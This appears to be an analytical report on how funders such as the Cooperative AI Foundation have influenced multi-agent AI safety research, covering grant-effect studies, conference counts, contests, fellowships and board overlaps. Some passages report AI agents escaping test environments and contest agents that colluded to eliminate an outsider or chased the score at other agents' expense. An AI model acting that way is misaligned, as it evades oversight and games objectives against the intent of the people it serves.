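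Myers estimated that a scientist would expect about $4 million to change direction by 30%, far more than the NIH awards under any of its common grant types. *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, reports that being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times as much effect on applying as being at the 80th percentile. So a targeted call mostly attracts scientists who were already working near its topic, which is more like selecting them than redirecting them.

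Myers also tested whether winning a grant changes what scientists publish. Because winners probably had better proposals than losers, Myers compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances differed because of unrelated limits on NIH budgets. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the topic of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years. If the three redirected researchers in the example behaved like this, the number of collusion projects would return to 21 a few years after the money ran out.

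Targeted calls aren't necessarily a waste. Myers found that their extra cost may be more than offset because more productive scientists pursue these grants. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026), by contrast, suggests that researchers who leave familiar areas may produce less impactful work, and it endorses funding people already working on the topic. That is good advice for a funder who wants strong papers, but it is a problem for one who wants to shape a field, because those people are the most likely to have done the work anyway.

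### Whether the grant or the call does the work

Myers's result suggests that funding changes what scientists study, but only slightly and temporarily. A Swedish study raises the possibility that something other than the money causes the change.

In *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?*, Mancuso and Broström (2026) followed applicants to the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research, which invites proposals on topics it chooses. The numbers here come from an earlier version, *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention* (2023), which covers 21 calls between 2011 and 2018, with 1,234 applications and 152 grants. The researchers compared the text of each call with the titles and abstracts of scientists' papers from five years before the call to five years after. They also matched applicants with similar Swedish scientists who could have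 applied but didn't.

Applicants moved towards the topic of the call by 0.123 standard deviations more than non-applicants. This is a small shift, roughly from the 50th percentile to the 55th. Surprisingly, rejected applicants moved almost as far, by 0.116 standard deviations. When Mancuso and Broström compared winners with rejected applicants directly, they found no significant difference.

One explanation is that applicants read up on the topic, find collaborators and develop ideas they pursue even without the grant. If so, a call can redirect far more researchers than it pays, and a funder's influence depends heavily on how many people apply. Another explanation is that the applicants were already moving towards the topic, in which case the call may have had no effect. Mancuso and Broström matched scientists on their earlier publications to reduce this problem, but they don't claim to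 have solved it. With so few winners, they could also have missed a modest effect of the money itself.

Evidence from clean energy is more encouraging for funders. *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* (Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues, 2026) compared scientists funded by the US Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation with matched controls. After the award, the funded scientists' papers moved closer to the grant's topic than the controls' papers did. The effect was largest for ARPA-E, an energy agency that deliberately looks for scientists new to the subject, and smaller for general calls. This supports the idea that a funder can bring in outsiders if it tries to. But the Swedish result is a reason for caution, since scientists who apply for energy grants may already have been turning towards energy.

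Other studies have compared targeted grants with open ones, where researchers choose their own topics. Madsen and Nielsen, in *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, matched 10,475 British recipients of the two kinds of grant in physics, engineering and bioscience. Those with targeted grants changed their research interests slightly more, but both groups tended to return to their earlier interests after the funding ended.

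The Research on Research Institute (RoRI), which studies how funders operate, looked at Norway and Switzerland in *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?* It found no clear evidence that targeted grants produced larger or more abrupt changes of topic than open ones. Papers that acknowledged a targeted grant did have a more distinctive focus, but the same researchers' wider output changed much less. Counting only the papers that acknowledged the funder would therefore show its gross influence but overstate its net influence, because the researchers as a group were still working on much the same things as before.

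The American energy result and the Norwegian and Swiss one may be compatible. ARPA-E was recruiting newcomers, whereas RoRI found that funders call programmes with very different aims and designs "targeted". An average across such programmes could easily hide one that works.

### The Rockefeller Foundation and molecular biology

All of these studies follow individual scientists for a few years, so they can't show whether a funder helped create a new field. Historians have debated that question mostly in the case of molecular biology.

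In the early 1930s the mathematician Warren Weaver ran the natural sciences division of the Rockefeller Foundation, then one of the richest private funders of science. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, Weaver wondered why scientists understood atoms so much better than people, and he wanted to bring the methods of physics and chemistry into biology. The foundation made this a priority from 1933, and Weaver later coined the name "molecular biology" for it.

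In the popular account, the foundation more or less created the field. *Rockefeller Foundation Establishes Molecular Biology* credits it with "almost singlehandedly rooting this new field of science", though the publisher, Philanthropy Roundtable, is an association of donors and has some reason to favor this account. The historian Robert Kohler also made a scholarly case for strong influence in *The Management of Science*, which treats Weaver as a manager of research who decided which kind of biology deserved to grow and looked for people to do it.

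Pnina Abir-Am, another historian, challenged this view in 1982. She accepted that the foundation had sped up the spread of molecular methods through the life sciences, but denied that it had directly built molecular biology's identity as a discipline. In her account, paying biologists to use physicists' instruments was different from working out the ideas that came to define the field.

The two historians disagree partly about what to measure. Even Abir-Am allows that the foundation affected the share of biologists who used tools from physics and chemistry, but the case that it affected the share who were asking how genes work is much weaker. Weaver's name for the field doesn't settle the matter, because some of the work it covered could have gone on as biochemistry or biophysics.

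*New scientific fields are triggered by powerful new methods* argues for a rival explanation, that new fields have a new tool in common rather than extra funding. X-ray devices, microscopes and spectrometers each made more than ten fields possible. Molecular biology depended on such instruments, so it might have appeared at about the same time without Weaver. Still, someone has to buy the instruments and persuade biologists to use them, and Abir-Am doesn't dispute that the Rockefeller Foundation did this. Historians can't settle the question because they have no control group to show how the field would have developed without the foundation.

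### What carries over to a small, young field

Myers's $4 million estimate almost certainly doesn't apply to multi-agent safety. Moving biomedical scientists to a new topic is expensive partly because a single piece of laboratory equipment can cost more than $100,000. A machine learning researcher who switches from studying single agents to studying groups of agents can keep the same computers, although large simulations are costly. Myers's other explanations, specialised knowledge and personal preference, apply to anyone who has spent ten years on one subject.

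The tendency to apply for grants that resemble one's existing work probably does carry over, which would help explain why most of the proposals CAIF received in 2024 were out of scope. CAIF awarded less than £1,900 per application on average that year, and nearly all applicants got nothing. Applicants couldn't have known the odds in advance, but with average funding that low, it made sense to submit a project they already had and very little sense to switch topics just to apply.

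A field's size also affects how easily a funder can shape it. Myers could assume that no scientist's decision affected anyone else's, because there were about 140,000 potential applicants. In a field with a few dozen established researchers, one prominent person who changes topic may bring along students and collaborators. Each project also makes up a larger share of a small field. Four extra projects raised collusion's share by 3.8 points in a field of 100 projects, but would raise it by only about 0.04 points in a field of 10,000. So even if researchers in a small field are as reluctant to change topic as virologists, a funder needs to persuade only a handful of them.

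A small grant may matter most to doctoral students. A $40,000 grant is little more than 1% of the budget of a laboratory that spends $3 million a year, so the laboratory's head would have little reason to change direction for it. The same grant could cover a student's living expenses for a year. Established researchers tend to return to their old topics when a grant ends, but a new student doesn't have one yet, so the effect could last for a whole career.

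The Swedish study offers some evidence against the idea that money influences younger researchers more. Mancuso and Broström split scientists by the number of years since their first publication, and the lack of any extra movement among grant winners was especially striking in the junior half. However, these juniors were leading their own applications for large grants, so most of them probably had a settled subject already. The result is therefore a reason to doubt the effect of early-career grants more than that of doctoral fellowships.

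Competition from rich companies is the biggest obstacle to applying the biomedical evidence to AI. In Myers's model, a scientist who ignores a targeted call can apply for an ordinary NIH grant or not apply at all. An AI researcher can also take a job at a company that pays several times an academic salary and supplies far more computing power. A charity may therefore have to pay more than Myers's method would suggest to get an experienced researcher to change topics, or accept that some of the people it trains will leave for industry. If they keep working on multi-agent safety there, a count of published papers may miss them.

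Companies may also study the same problems for their own reasons once their agents start dealing with each other. A grant would then affect when the research happens, and perhaps who can read it, more than whether it happens. If a company would have started studying collusion between its agents in 2028, a charity that funds the same research in 2026 gets it started two years earlier. That could matter a lot if businesses let those agents set prices in 2027.

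## What the evidence shows about the field

If funders and research agendas have shaped multi-agent safety, calls for proposals should come before most of the papers on their topics, and the funders should be named in those papers' acknowledgments. Researchers who had no part in writing the agendas should have begun using the agendas' terms. People whose training a funder paid for should still be working on the subject a few years later.

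All of this could also happen if funders had little influence. A funder who follows the technology closely may issue a call for proposals just before many papers that would have appeared anyway, and researchers thank funders for work they would have done regardless. The obvious alternative explanation is that companies widely deployed agents built on language models, the agents began interacting with each other, and researchers noticed the problems on their own.

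### Eight years of conference papers

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* provides the most useful count. It covers all 55,794 papers accepted between 2019 and mid-2026 at three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A language model read each paper's title and abstract and classed the paper as AI safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It classed 2,328 papers (4.2%) as AI safety and assigned each of those to one of 17 topics.

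| Year | Safety's share | Papers on safety | Papers on all subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The team also searched the full text of the safety papers for a list of safety organisations and funders. Researchers credited Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) in 120 papers, only about 5% of the safety papers. That was still far more than the next philanthropic funders, the Long-Term Future Fund (10 papers) and the Future of Life Institute (8).

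In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a tracked organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers that the team could check had one. Nine papers are too few to support a percentage, so it is better to compare 2026 with all the earlier years combined. Over the whole period, about 600 of roughly 2,300 papers had a tracked link. If the team used the same definition throughout, the share was about a third before 2026 and only about a sixth in 2026. Papers with no tracked link rose from 4 in 2019 to 804 in 2026, which accounts for 85% of the growth in papers between those years.

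This counts against the view that safety funders drove the growth of safety research, though it may have other explanations. The team estimates that it missed around 10% of affiliations, but correcting for that would raise the 2026 figure only from about 16% to 17.5%. A more serious problem is that the list may leave out newer funders. A researcher who changed topic after reading an agenda, or after preparing a grant application that failed, would also count as an outsider. The Swedish study of targeted grants suggests that there could be many such people, since rejected applicants shifted their research almost as much as winners did.

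The totals depend heavily on what counts as safety. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from ETO, a research-tracking project at Georgetown University, uses a very broad definition and a much larger collection of articles than the conference count. It reports about 45,000 safety articles between 2018 and 2023, or 2% of AI research. The conference count has 215 papers for 2019 to 2023. Both show fast growth, but dividing a funder's papers by the conference total instead of ETO's would make its share of the field look about 200 times larger.

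### The 45 papers on multi-agent safety

The model assigned 45 papers to multi-agent safety, making it the ninth largest of the 17 topics. These papers make up 1.9% of the safety papers and less than 0.1% of all accepted papers. Interpretability, the study of how models work internally, has 657 papers.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* gives only a single total for the 45 multi-agent safety papers, so it doesn't show whether the topic's share of safety research has risen. A rising count could mislead. If multi-agent safety had made up 1.9% of safety papers every year, there would have been about four papers before 2024 and 41 since. A funder could point to a tenfold increase even though the topic's share hadn't changed.

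It is also unclear from the write-up whether the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) was among the tracked funders. If it was, researchers credited it in at most ten safety papers, since no philanthropic funder except Open Philanthropy was credited in more. If it wasn't, papers funded only by CAIF would count as coming from outside the safety community. The team has published its data, so anyone could sort the papers by year and funder by reading 45 acknowledgement sections. This would take a day or two and would give better evidence of CAIF's influence than any published figure.

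Even then, 45 is probably too low. Each safety paper gets only one topic, so a paper on how to monitor colluding agents might be counted under monitoring. Work on cooperation may also not be classified as safety at all. CAIF sponsored both of the contests described below, and the abstracts of the two papers that report them discuss cooperation at length without using the word "safety". A model could reasonably classify those papers as "general capabilities" rather than "AI safety".

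Because the topic is so rare, small classification errors can greatly change the count. The model placed 53,466 papers outside safety. If one in a thousand of those were about multi-agent safety, the true count would be 98, more than double the reported one.

The count also leaves out workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, where much safety research appears. AI control, which studies how to use a model safely even if it may be working against its users, is a well-known research programme but has only nine conference papers. For the same reason, the count would miss most of the agendas that name multi-agent problems.

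Broader surveys have a related bias. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, which Coefficient Giving funded, acknowledges that it mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems that people can already write papers about. A new name makes a problem more legible, so surveyors may find more work on it before researchers start doing more.

### Whether the calls came first

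CAIF's recent funding calls are too new to explain much of the count. Its 2025 round closed in January 2025, so few of the resulting projects could have reached a conference before 2026. The $10 million joint call closed in August 2026, after the last conference in the count had chosen its papers, so it can't have funded any of the papers counted. Safety's share rose most in a single year between 2023 and 2024, before both calls.

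CAIF based its contests on tools that others had already built. DeepMind researchers published Melting Pot, a set of simulated worlds for testing how agents treat one another, in 2021 and expanded it in 2022. CAIF and Google DeepMind sponsored a contest based on it in 2023. That year, DeepMind researchers also released Concordia, in which agents built on language models interact in plain English. The contest that used Concordia followed a year later.

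In this case, the researchers had the method before CAIF helped to spread it. That order is evidence against a simple account in which the funder names a problem and researchers then work out how to study it. CAIF may still have brought these tools to people who would never otherwise have tried them.

### Acknowledgements and shared vocabulary

Both contest papers acknowledge sponsorship from CAIF and Google DeepMind, and Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) also credit a CAIF grant in *Melting Pot Contest*. These are among the clearest cases in the field of funding affecting what gets studied, since the papers could not have been written without the contests. They are also unusual, because most researchers who thank a funder had a project in mind before they applied.

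The papers also use the agendas' vocabulary. Trivedi and colleagues cite Dafoe and colleagues when they define cooperative AI, and they say they want "differential progress" on cooperative intelligence. They also repeat the warning that an agent that can make believable promises may be able to make believable threats.

The shared terms mostly show that the same people kept using them. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai et al., 2025) lists 18 main authors, ten of whom were affiliated with CAIF or Google DeepMind, the contest's two sponsors. Joel Leibo of DeepMind worked on both contest papers and co-wrote the 2020 agenda with seven others.

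Grant summaries are also weak evidence that funders shape which problems get studied. The Cooperative AI Foundation describes Sophia Hatz's project on coercion in terms of "dual-use capabilities" and the credibility of commitments, the same terms its guidelines use for the problem. But an applicant has good reason to use the funder's terms, and the funder may have edited the summary.

A better test would be to look for researchers with no CAIF grant or CAIF co-author who use "miscoordination" or "emergent agency" to describe a problem in the same sense as Hammond and colleagues. The test would also have to check that adopting the terms changed what these researchers study, since they might only have relabelled their existing work.

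### What the contests attracted

Trivedi and colleagues report that more than 600 people in over 100 teams took part in the Melting Pot contest. Of these teams, 73 submitted agents in the development phase and 23 reached the final evaluation. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Contest* lists $10,000 in prizes, up to $50,000 in computing credits and $10,000 in travel grants, so the sponsors drew a lot of attention for the price of a small research grant.

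It's less clear that the attention went where the organisers wanted. Each team trained a group of agents, which then met unfamiliar agents in situations the team hadn't seen. The organisers ranked teams by their own agents' average score. They had chosen situations in which agents could do well by cooperating, but the ranking didn't reward cooperation itself. Suppose one strategy gets a team's agents 10 points each and the unfamiliar agents 2, while another gets every agent 8. The first strategy would rank higher, even though the second is much closer to what CAIF means by cooperative intelligence.

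The winning team wrote fixed rules by hand for each of the four worlds. In one recorded game, two of a team's agents worked together to kill the only outsider and then shared its territory. Trivedi and colleagues found that teams with high scores often left the other agents badly off, and they concluded that using several measures of welfare would have better discouraged this.

A later analysis, *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), reached a similar conclusion by a different method, inferring each entry's abilities from the demands of each situation. The best entries were more likely to score highly in situations that required no cooperative ability, and some weaker entries were better at particular kinds of cooperation. So the sponsors did influence what people worked on, but participants followed the scoring rule more closely than the agenda behind it. Grant applicants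 face a weaker version of this incentive whenever a funder publishes its assessment criteria.

The Concordia contest a year later had 197 participants. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest* describes the 878 entries as "submission attempts", and only 25 teams submitted agents for the final evaluation, so there were about 35 attempts for each of those teams. Participation was lower than for Melting Pot, but the two contests required different skills, so the drop doesn't show that interest was fading.

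Participants designed the instructions, memory and other components around a fixed language model. The resulting agents had to haggle over fruit, organise a strike or negotiate an alliance between villages. They scored 0.43 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. CAIF reported that 15 of the 25 final entries did better than the strongest agent the organisers supplied. Smith and colleagues found that only five beat a simple "rational" agent by a statistically significant margin. All the entries ran on Gemma 2, a small model that is now well out of date, so the scores are weak evidence about current agents.

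CAIF ran the contest mainly to build a community of researchers interested in cooperation between language models, and only secondarily to produce better agents. The results are encouraging for the main aim, because neither of the top two winners came from the universities that dominate CAIF's grants. First place went to a doctoral candidate at Korea University and second place to an independent researcher. CAIF hasn't published any figures on whether they kept working on cooperation afterwards, which matters more than how many people entered.

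### Whether trainees stay

A doctoral fellowship should have a longer effect than a contest, because it reaches students while they are choosing their subject. Applications to the Cooperative AI Foundation's fellowship rose from 150 in its first year to 240 for 2026. The foundation calls this a 35% increase, but the figures imply 60%. However, a fellowship that offered some students up to $40,000 a year would probably have drawn more applicants even if enthusiasm for the subject had stayed the same.

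The 2026 fellows' biographies suggest that CAIF did more to select many of them than to change their research direction. Nine of the 14 mention multi-agent work. Two fellows are students of Jakob Foerster at Oxford, and another is supervised by Ariel Procaccia and Finale Doshi-Velez at Harvard. All three supervisors have had CAIF grants. This could mean either that the fellowship goes to people who were already working in the area, or that the earlier grants worked and these laboratories are now training new researchers in it. The fellows also wrote the biographies for CAIF's website, so they had reason to stress the connection to its work.

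The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) also pays for places on other organisations' programmes. According to its *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers*, it spent about $34,000 on two scholars at MATS, which pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors. One worked on measuring how much power an agent acquires, and the other on whether language models can accurately estimate the reliability of their own answers. Both went on to the programme's extension phase. That is a good sign but very little evidence about careers, because only two people were involved and they stayed for just a few more months on a programme that supports them.

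Some people can be traced from one activity to another. Akash Kundu is listed among the notable participants in the Concordia contest, and someone of the same name was a fellow in a later programme in South Africa. *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*, from the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), names two other funders of that programme, so CAIF would deserve only part of the credit even if every fellow stayed in the field. Others move to companies. Akbir Khan, who received one of CAIF's early grants, was at Anthropic by the time the Melting Pot paper came out.

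In CAIF's impact report, which covers its work up to the end of 2024, Tilli acknowledges that the report can show little about CAIF's impact, because the work typically takes years to produce results and many of the projects CAIF has funded are unfinished. The report therefore concentrates on what CAIF did and why it expects this to help. Much of the early evidence is what people said at events. At one summer school, 74% of participants said they felt more motivated to pursue a career in cooperative AI, and most of the senior researchers at a retreat said it had led to new collaborations.

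People often feel motivated at the end of a good week, so those answers are worth checking against what they do next. CAIF could run a much better test by following the roughly 29 applicants it considered strong but turned away in the fellowship's first year. If most of them are also working on cooperative AI in 2028, the fellowship changed few careers. CAIF can reasonably claim some of the credit if the fellows are working on it and the rejected applicants have moved on.

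### Money and attention across AI safety

A public dataset of 323 AI safety events from 2005 to June 2026 allows a comparison with neighbouring topics. Its compiler compared recorded grants with the number of preprints matching certain keywords and found that the two rarely rise together.

Interpretability is the extreme case of papers outpacing grants. Matching preprints rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025, but the dataset has only about $1 million in grants for the topic. By the compiler's calculation, it received 37 times as much attention as expected from its funding. AI control had grants from 2021, and its papers increased only later. So a funder can apparently support one topic early and give little to another that grows quickly.

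The figure of 37 is fragile, though. The dataset also has $326 million for "field-building", which includes general funds and fellowships. If 5% of that money ended up supporting interpretability, the gap would shrink from 37 times to about two times. Companies also do a lot of interpretability research with their own money, which isn't in the grant totals.

The compiler warns that keyword counts are a rough measure of attention and that some of the increase came from widening the search terms. The list of events includes only what the compiler recorded, and those records are more complete for recent years. The compiler also notes that some sums are planned government budgets while others are actual grants, and that any explanation of why money and attention moved is the compiler's own interpretation.

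The dataset has very little on multi-agent safety. It lists one new organisation that works on aligning multiple agents. Macroscopic Ventures, CAIF's backer, is among the grantmakers that the compiler added, but the itemised total of $764 million includes none of its money. Funding and research output can diverge, so a large grant total for multi-agent safety wouldn't by itself imply a large body of work.

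### Uptake in official documents

Governments and international bodies can take up an agenda without paying for any research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, led by Casper and Mindermann (2026), had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Multi-agent problems now have a clear place in it. A companion report on managing agents includes "multi-agent stability" among its ten principles. The priorities for agents in the economy include adversarial testing of several agents working together and infrastructure to identify agents so people can trace their actions. Another priority is monitoring groups of deployed agents for coordinated cyberattacks.

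These overlap with the 2026 joint call, which also asks for testbeds, identity systems and oversight of groups. But the executive summary explains the new attention to agents by the sharp increase in their deployment in 2025 and the extremely fast growth in popularity of OpenClaw, an open-source agent. It doesn't use the term "cooperative AI". The summary is mainly about companies hesitating to adopt agents they can't trust, which is very different from Clifton's worry about failed bargains between very powerful systems.

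Ideas could still have reached the document through its contributors, who include Alan Chan, the second author of the Hammond taxonomy, and Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind. But with more than 100 contributors, it would be surprising if nobody had read the agendas, and one person's presence doesn't show that the section on groups of agents would have been different without that person.

CAIF tried to influence European rules directly. Tilli reports that it took part in the consultation on the code of practice for the EU's AI Act and argued for including multi-agent risks. Its participation doesn't show that it changed the code, since companies, academics and campaigners were making their own arguments at the same time. To show an effect, someone would have to compare successive drafts and find that wording close to CAIF's appeared after CAIF had proposed it. Similar textual evidence would be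 needed for the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that the Singapore document is meant to complement. A passage there on interacting agents would be stronger evidence of influence if it cited one of the agendas or used the taxonomy's three failure modes than if it only observed that agents now interact.

### What agents in wide use would explain

The rival account is that researchers turned to multi-agent problems because those problems had started to occur in practice. Someone whose two coding agents keep undoing each other's changes can see that agents can miscoordinate without hearing it from a foundation. The recent incidents in which agents broke out of their test environments also made their behaviour outside those environments hard to ignore.

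This account fits the sequence of CAIF's contests. The 2023 contest used agents that learned by trial and error in simple games. Its organisers announced that the next would use language models, and Smith and colleagues say the field had moved because these models had become better at understanding and interacting with people. CAIF then told grant applicants that it doubted the older methods would carry over to more complex systems. In this case the technology changed the funder's priorities, though the funder may then have changed other people's.

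The spread of language models explains why safety research grew so fast outside the organisations that fund it. The number of papers jumped between 2023 and 2024, soon after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 made these models familiar to almost every machine learning researcher. No safety funder increased its spending nearly enough to pay for so many additional papers.

But the technology alone can't explain which problems get studied. If it did, researchers should have concentrated on failures within systems that work for a single principal, since most multi-agent systems still do. CAIF, its backer and the 2020 agendas were paying for or promoting work on bargaining between agents with different owners when hardly any such agents existed. In several cases, a funder was interested in the problem before it was common.

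Technology and funding can also influence research in sequence. AI agents might spread, leading a funder to issue a call for proposals, with papers following a year later. The call would precede the papers, but the spread of agents would have prompted both. Timing alone therefore does little to distinguish the two explanations, and other observations do so better.

| Observation | If funders and agendas matter most | If the spread of agents matters most | Evidence so far |
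|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the papers | Mostly people with ties to the funders | Many people with no ties | Most recent safety papers have no tracked tie, but the figure for multi-agent papers is unpublished |
| Which problems grow | Those the funders favour, such as bargaining between different owners' agents | Those that users already meet, such as failures in one owner's team of agents | No published count |
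| Which methods spread | Those the funders backed early | Those that suit the systems in use | CAIF followed the field from game-playing agents to language models |
| What happens when grants end | Researchers return to their earlier subjects | Researchers carry on | Too early to say |

The choice of problems is the most informative of these, because the spread of agents should help all multi-agent research, while CAIF favours only some of it. Suppose that over four years, papers on agents with different owners, the kind CAIF favours, rise from 10 to 40, and papers on agents with a single owner rise from 10 to 30. If both kinds would otherwise have grown equally fast, the spread of agents explains the tripling, and funders and agendas explain at most the ten extra papers. The favoured kind's share would rise from 50% to 57%, a real effect but a much smaller one than if funders and agendas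 explained all 30 additional papers.

Current evidence suggests that the spread of language models explains the speed of safety research's growth and its shift in methods better than funding does. Funders' effect is easiest to see in work that wouldn't exist without them, such as the contests, the fellowships and some early research on conflict between agents. We don't yet know whether funders have changed multi-agent safety's share of the field or the balance of problems within it.

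The comparison between one owner and several is flawed because agents with different owners will become more common, and researchers would then study them anyway. Auctions might be a better comparison, since they involve agents with different owners bidding against each other. The spread of agents should therefore encourage research on auctions too, but in 2025 CAIF told applicants that auctions weren't a priority. If papers on contracts and sanctions between agents come to far outnumber papers on auctions over the next few years, and many of the people writing them had no grant, it will be hard to attribute the difference to the technology alone.

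## Whether too few people set the agenda

Funders may turn out to have only modest influence over multi-agent safety, but it would still matter how many people share it. The worry that too few do can be set out as an argument:

1. The same people write the research agendas, advise the funders and receive the grants.
2. This overlap narrows what researchers propose and what funders approve.
3. The field's list of problems therefore reflects one circle's outlook.

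Too few people could set the agenda without anyone doing anything wrong. If ten reviewers all trained in game theory and each honestly picks the best proposal from a pile, they may well agree, and all ten may reject a sociologist's proposal.

### Who holds which roles

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) has five trustees and seven advisers. The employers below come from CAIF's own list, and the trustees' starting dates come from the Charity Commission's *Trustees COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION*.

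| Person | Post at CAIF | Employer | Part in the main agendas | CAIF research grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gillian Hadfield | Trustee since 2021, now chair | Johns Hopkins University | Advised on the 2025 taxonomy | None listed |
| Allan Dafoe | Trustee since 2021, chair until May 2025 | Google DeepMind | Led the 2020 cooperative AI paper | None listed |
| Audrey Tang | Trustee since May 2025 | Taiwan (cyber ambassador) | None | None listed |
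| Jesse Clifton | Trustee since June 2025 | Macroscopic Ventures | Wrote the 2020 agenda on conflict and helped organise the taxonomy | None listed |
| Thore Graepel | Trustee since October 2025 | Google DeepMind and University College London | Co-wrote the 2020 paper | None listed |
| Vincent Conitzer | Adviser | Carnegie Mellon and Oxford | Advised on the taxonomy | $500,000, 2021–25 |
| Jakob Foerster | Adviser | Oxford | Led the taxonomy's section on miscoordination | £166,370, 2021–23 |
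| Natasha Jaques | Adviser | University of Washington and Google DeepMind | None | $450,000 with Sergey Levine, 2023–25 |
| Joel Leibo | Adviser | Google DeepMind | Co-wrote the 2020 paper and co-led the taxonomy's section on conflict | None listed |
| Edward Hughes | Adviser | Inherent | Co-wrote the 2020 paper and co-led the taxonomy's section on conflict | None listed |
| Kate Larson | Adviser | University of Waterloo | Co-wrote the 2020 paper and advised on the taxonomy | None listed |
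| Noam Brown | Adviser | OpenAI | None | None listed |

Nine of these 12 people helped write at least one agenda, and three have had CAIF grants. Only Conitzer and Foerster fit the claim that "the same people" contribute to an agenda, advise CAIF and receive its money. There is much better support for the looser claim that the people in these roles come from one small network. Five of the eight people who wrote the 2020 paper now hold a post at CAIF. *Thore Graepel Joins Board of Trustees* (Norman and Hammond, 2025) credits Graepel with co-writing two papers that "launched cooperative AI as a field".

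Clifton's roles overlap the most. Clifton wrote one of the founding agendas, co-led the taxonomy's section on conflict, makes grants for CAIF's main backer and now sits on CAIF's board. One trustee in five can't win a vote alone, but the backer hardly needs the seat to have influence. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2023* (2023), 99% of that year's income (£1,948,409 of £1,970,726) came from the backer, then called Polaris Ventures. The money is part of a four-year commitment, which gives CAIF some security from one year to the next, but the staff and trustees know that the backer will decide whether to renew it.

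The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) seems to see it as a problem that too few people set the agenda. Its 2026 advert for a chief executive made "building a diversified funding base" part of the job, and CAIF hired someone who was not a multi-agent researcher. *CAIF Appoints First CEO* (Fernández Ashman, 2026) announced that Brigit Goebelbecker would start in October 2026 after two years working on strategy at the UK AI Security Institute.

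### When the advisers got their grants

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) appears to have chosen some of its advisers from among people it already funded. Conitzer's and Foerster's grants began in 2021 and Jaques's in 2023, and CAIF said at the end of 2023 that some leading researchers would take on official advisory roles in 2024. These dates mostly suggest that the three became advisers after CAIF funded them, which looks much better than if they had been advising it at the time.

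CAIF already had an "informal circle of advisors" before 2024 but didn't say who was in it. Conitzer's and Jaques's grants ran until 2025, so each was probably an advisor and a grantee at the same time for a year or more.

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) awarded its two earliest grants, to Conitzer and Foerster, without an open competition, and said when it announced them that it could not yet accept applications. They make up about 19% of the value of CAIF's 17 listed grants. Both researchers were obvious choices for a new charity with a handful of staff. But a network reproduces itself most easily at this stage, because the first grantees go on to train students and advise the funder. CAIF's *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* introduces Emanuel Tewolde, a student in Conitzer's lab, as a fellow.

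The 2024 round is a better test of whether advisers steered money towards themselves, because outside advisers sat on the committee that recommended grants that year. The Cooperative AI Foundation's payments to universities in 2024 match its grants to Finale Doshi-Velez at Harvard, Mithun Chakraborty and Michael Wellman at Michigan, and Max Kleiman-Weiner at Washington, none of whom is an adviser. We don't know how many advisers applied, so this is only modest evidence that they didn't favour themselves.

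Even these winners have connections to the circle. Wellman was leading a section of the taxonomy CAIF was then preparing, and Kleiman-Weiner works at the same university as Jaques. In a field this small, someone looking for links will nearly always find one, so a list of links proves little unless we know how many to expect.

The accounts for 2023 and 2024 record no related-party transactions, which is reassuring about the trustees. But in accounting, the term mainly covers trustees, senior managers, their close families and organisations they control, so a grant to an adviser's university wouldn't normally count.

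In July 2025 the Cooperative AI Foundation listed a grant of £74,344 for Mia Taylor's project at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which was one of Clifton's affiliations when the taxonomy came out that February. Clifton became a trustee of the foundation in June. The only dates in the listing are the project's years, so readers can't tell from it whether Clifton was already on the board when the foundation approved the grant, or took any part in the decision. There may be nothing to object to, and the foundation could settle the matter by publishing who stepped aside from the decision.

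### Grantees among the taxonomy's authors

The taxonomy has 44 authors, including seven of the 21 researchers named in CAIF's 17 listed grants: Barfuss, Conitzer, Foerster, Khan, Parkes, Schroeder de Witt and Wellman. CAIF and its partners later cited the taxonomy as an inspiration for their joint call.

Whether seven is a lot depends on the size of the field. If the organisers had drawn the 44 authors at random from 132 suitable researchers, including 21 grantees, the expected number of grantees would have been 21 × 44 ÷ 132 = 7. With 500 suitable researchers, it would have been fewer than two. Nobody has counted the suitable researchers, but CAIF's retreats for senior researchers drew about 30 people in 2023 and 38 in 2024. Those numbers may indicate a small field, but they also depend on whom CAIF chose to invite.

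Hammond and colleagues list who did what, which makes it possible to check whether CAIF grantees used the taxonomy to promote their own subjects. Grantees led four of the ten sections on failure modes and risk factors: Foerster on miscoordination, Wellman on information asymmetries, Barfuss on destabilising dynamics and Schroeder de Witt on multi-agent security.

Leading a section doesn't seem to have brought money to its subject. Miscoordination has received about 3% of CAIF's listed funding, and none of the 17 grants is mainly about multi-agent security. Information asymmetries have received more than any other risk factor, but CAIF awarded most of that money before the taxonomy came out. However, the 2026 joint call includes work on security, so it will be worth seeing who wins those awards.

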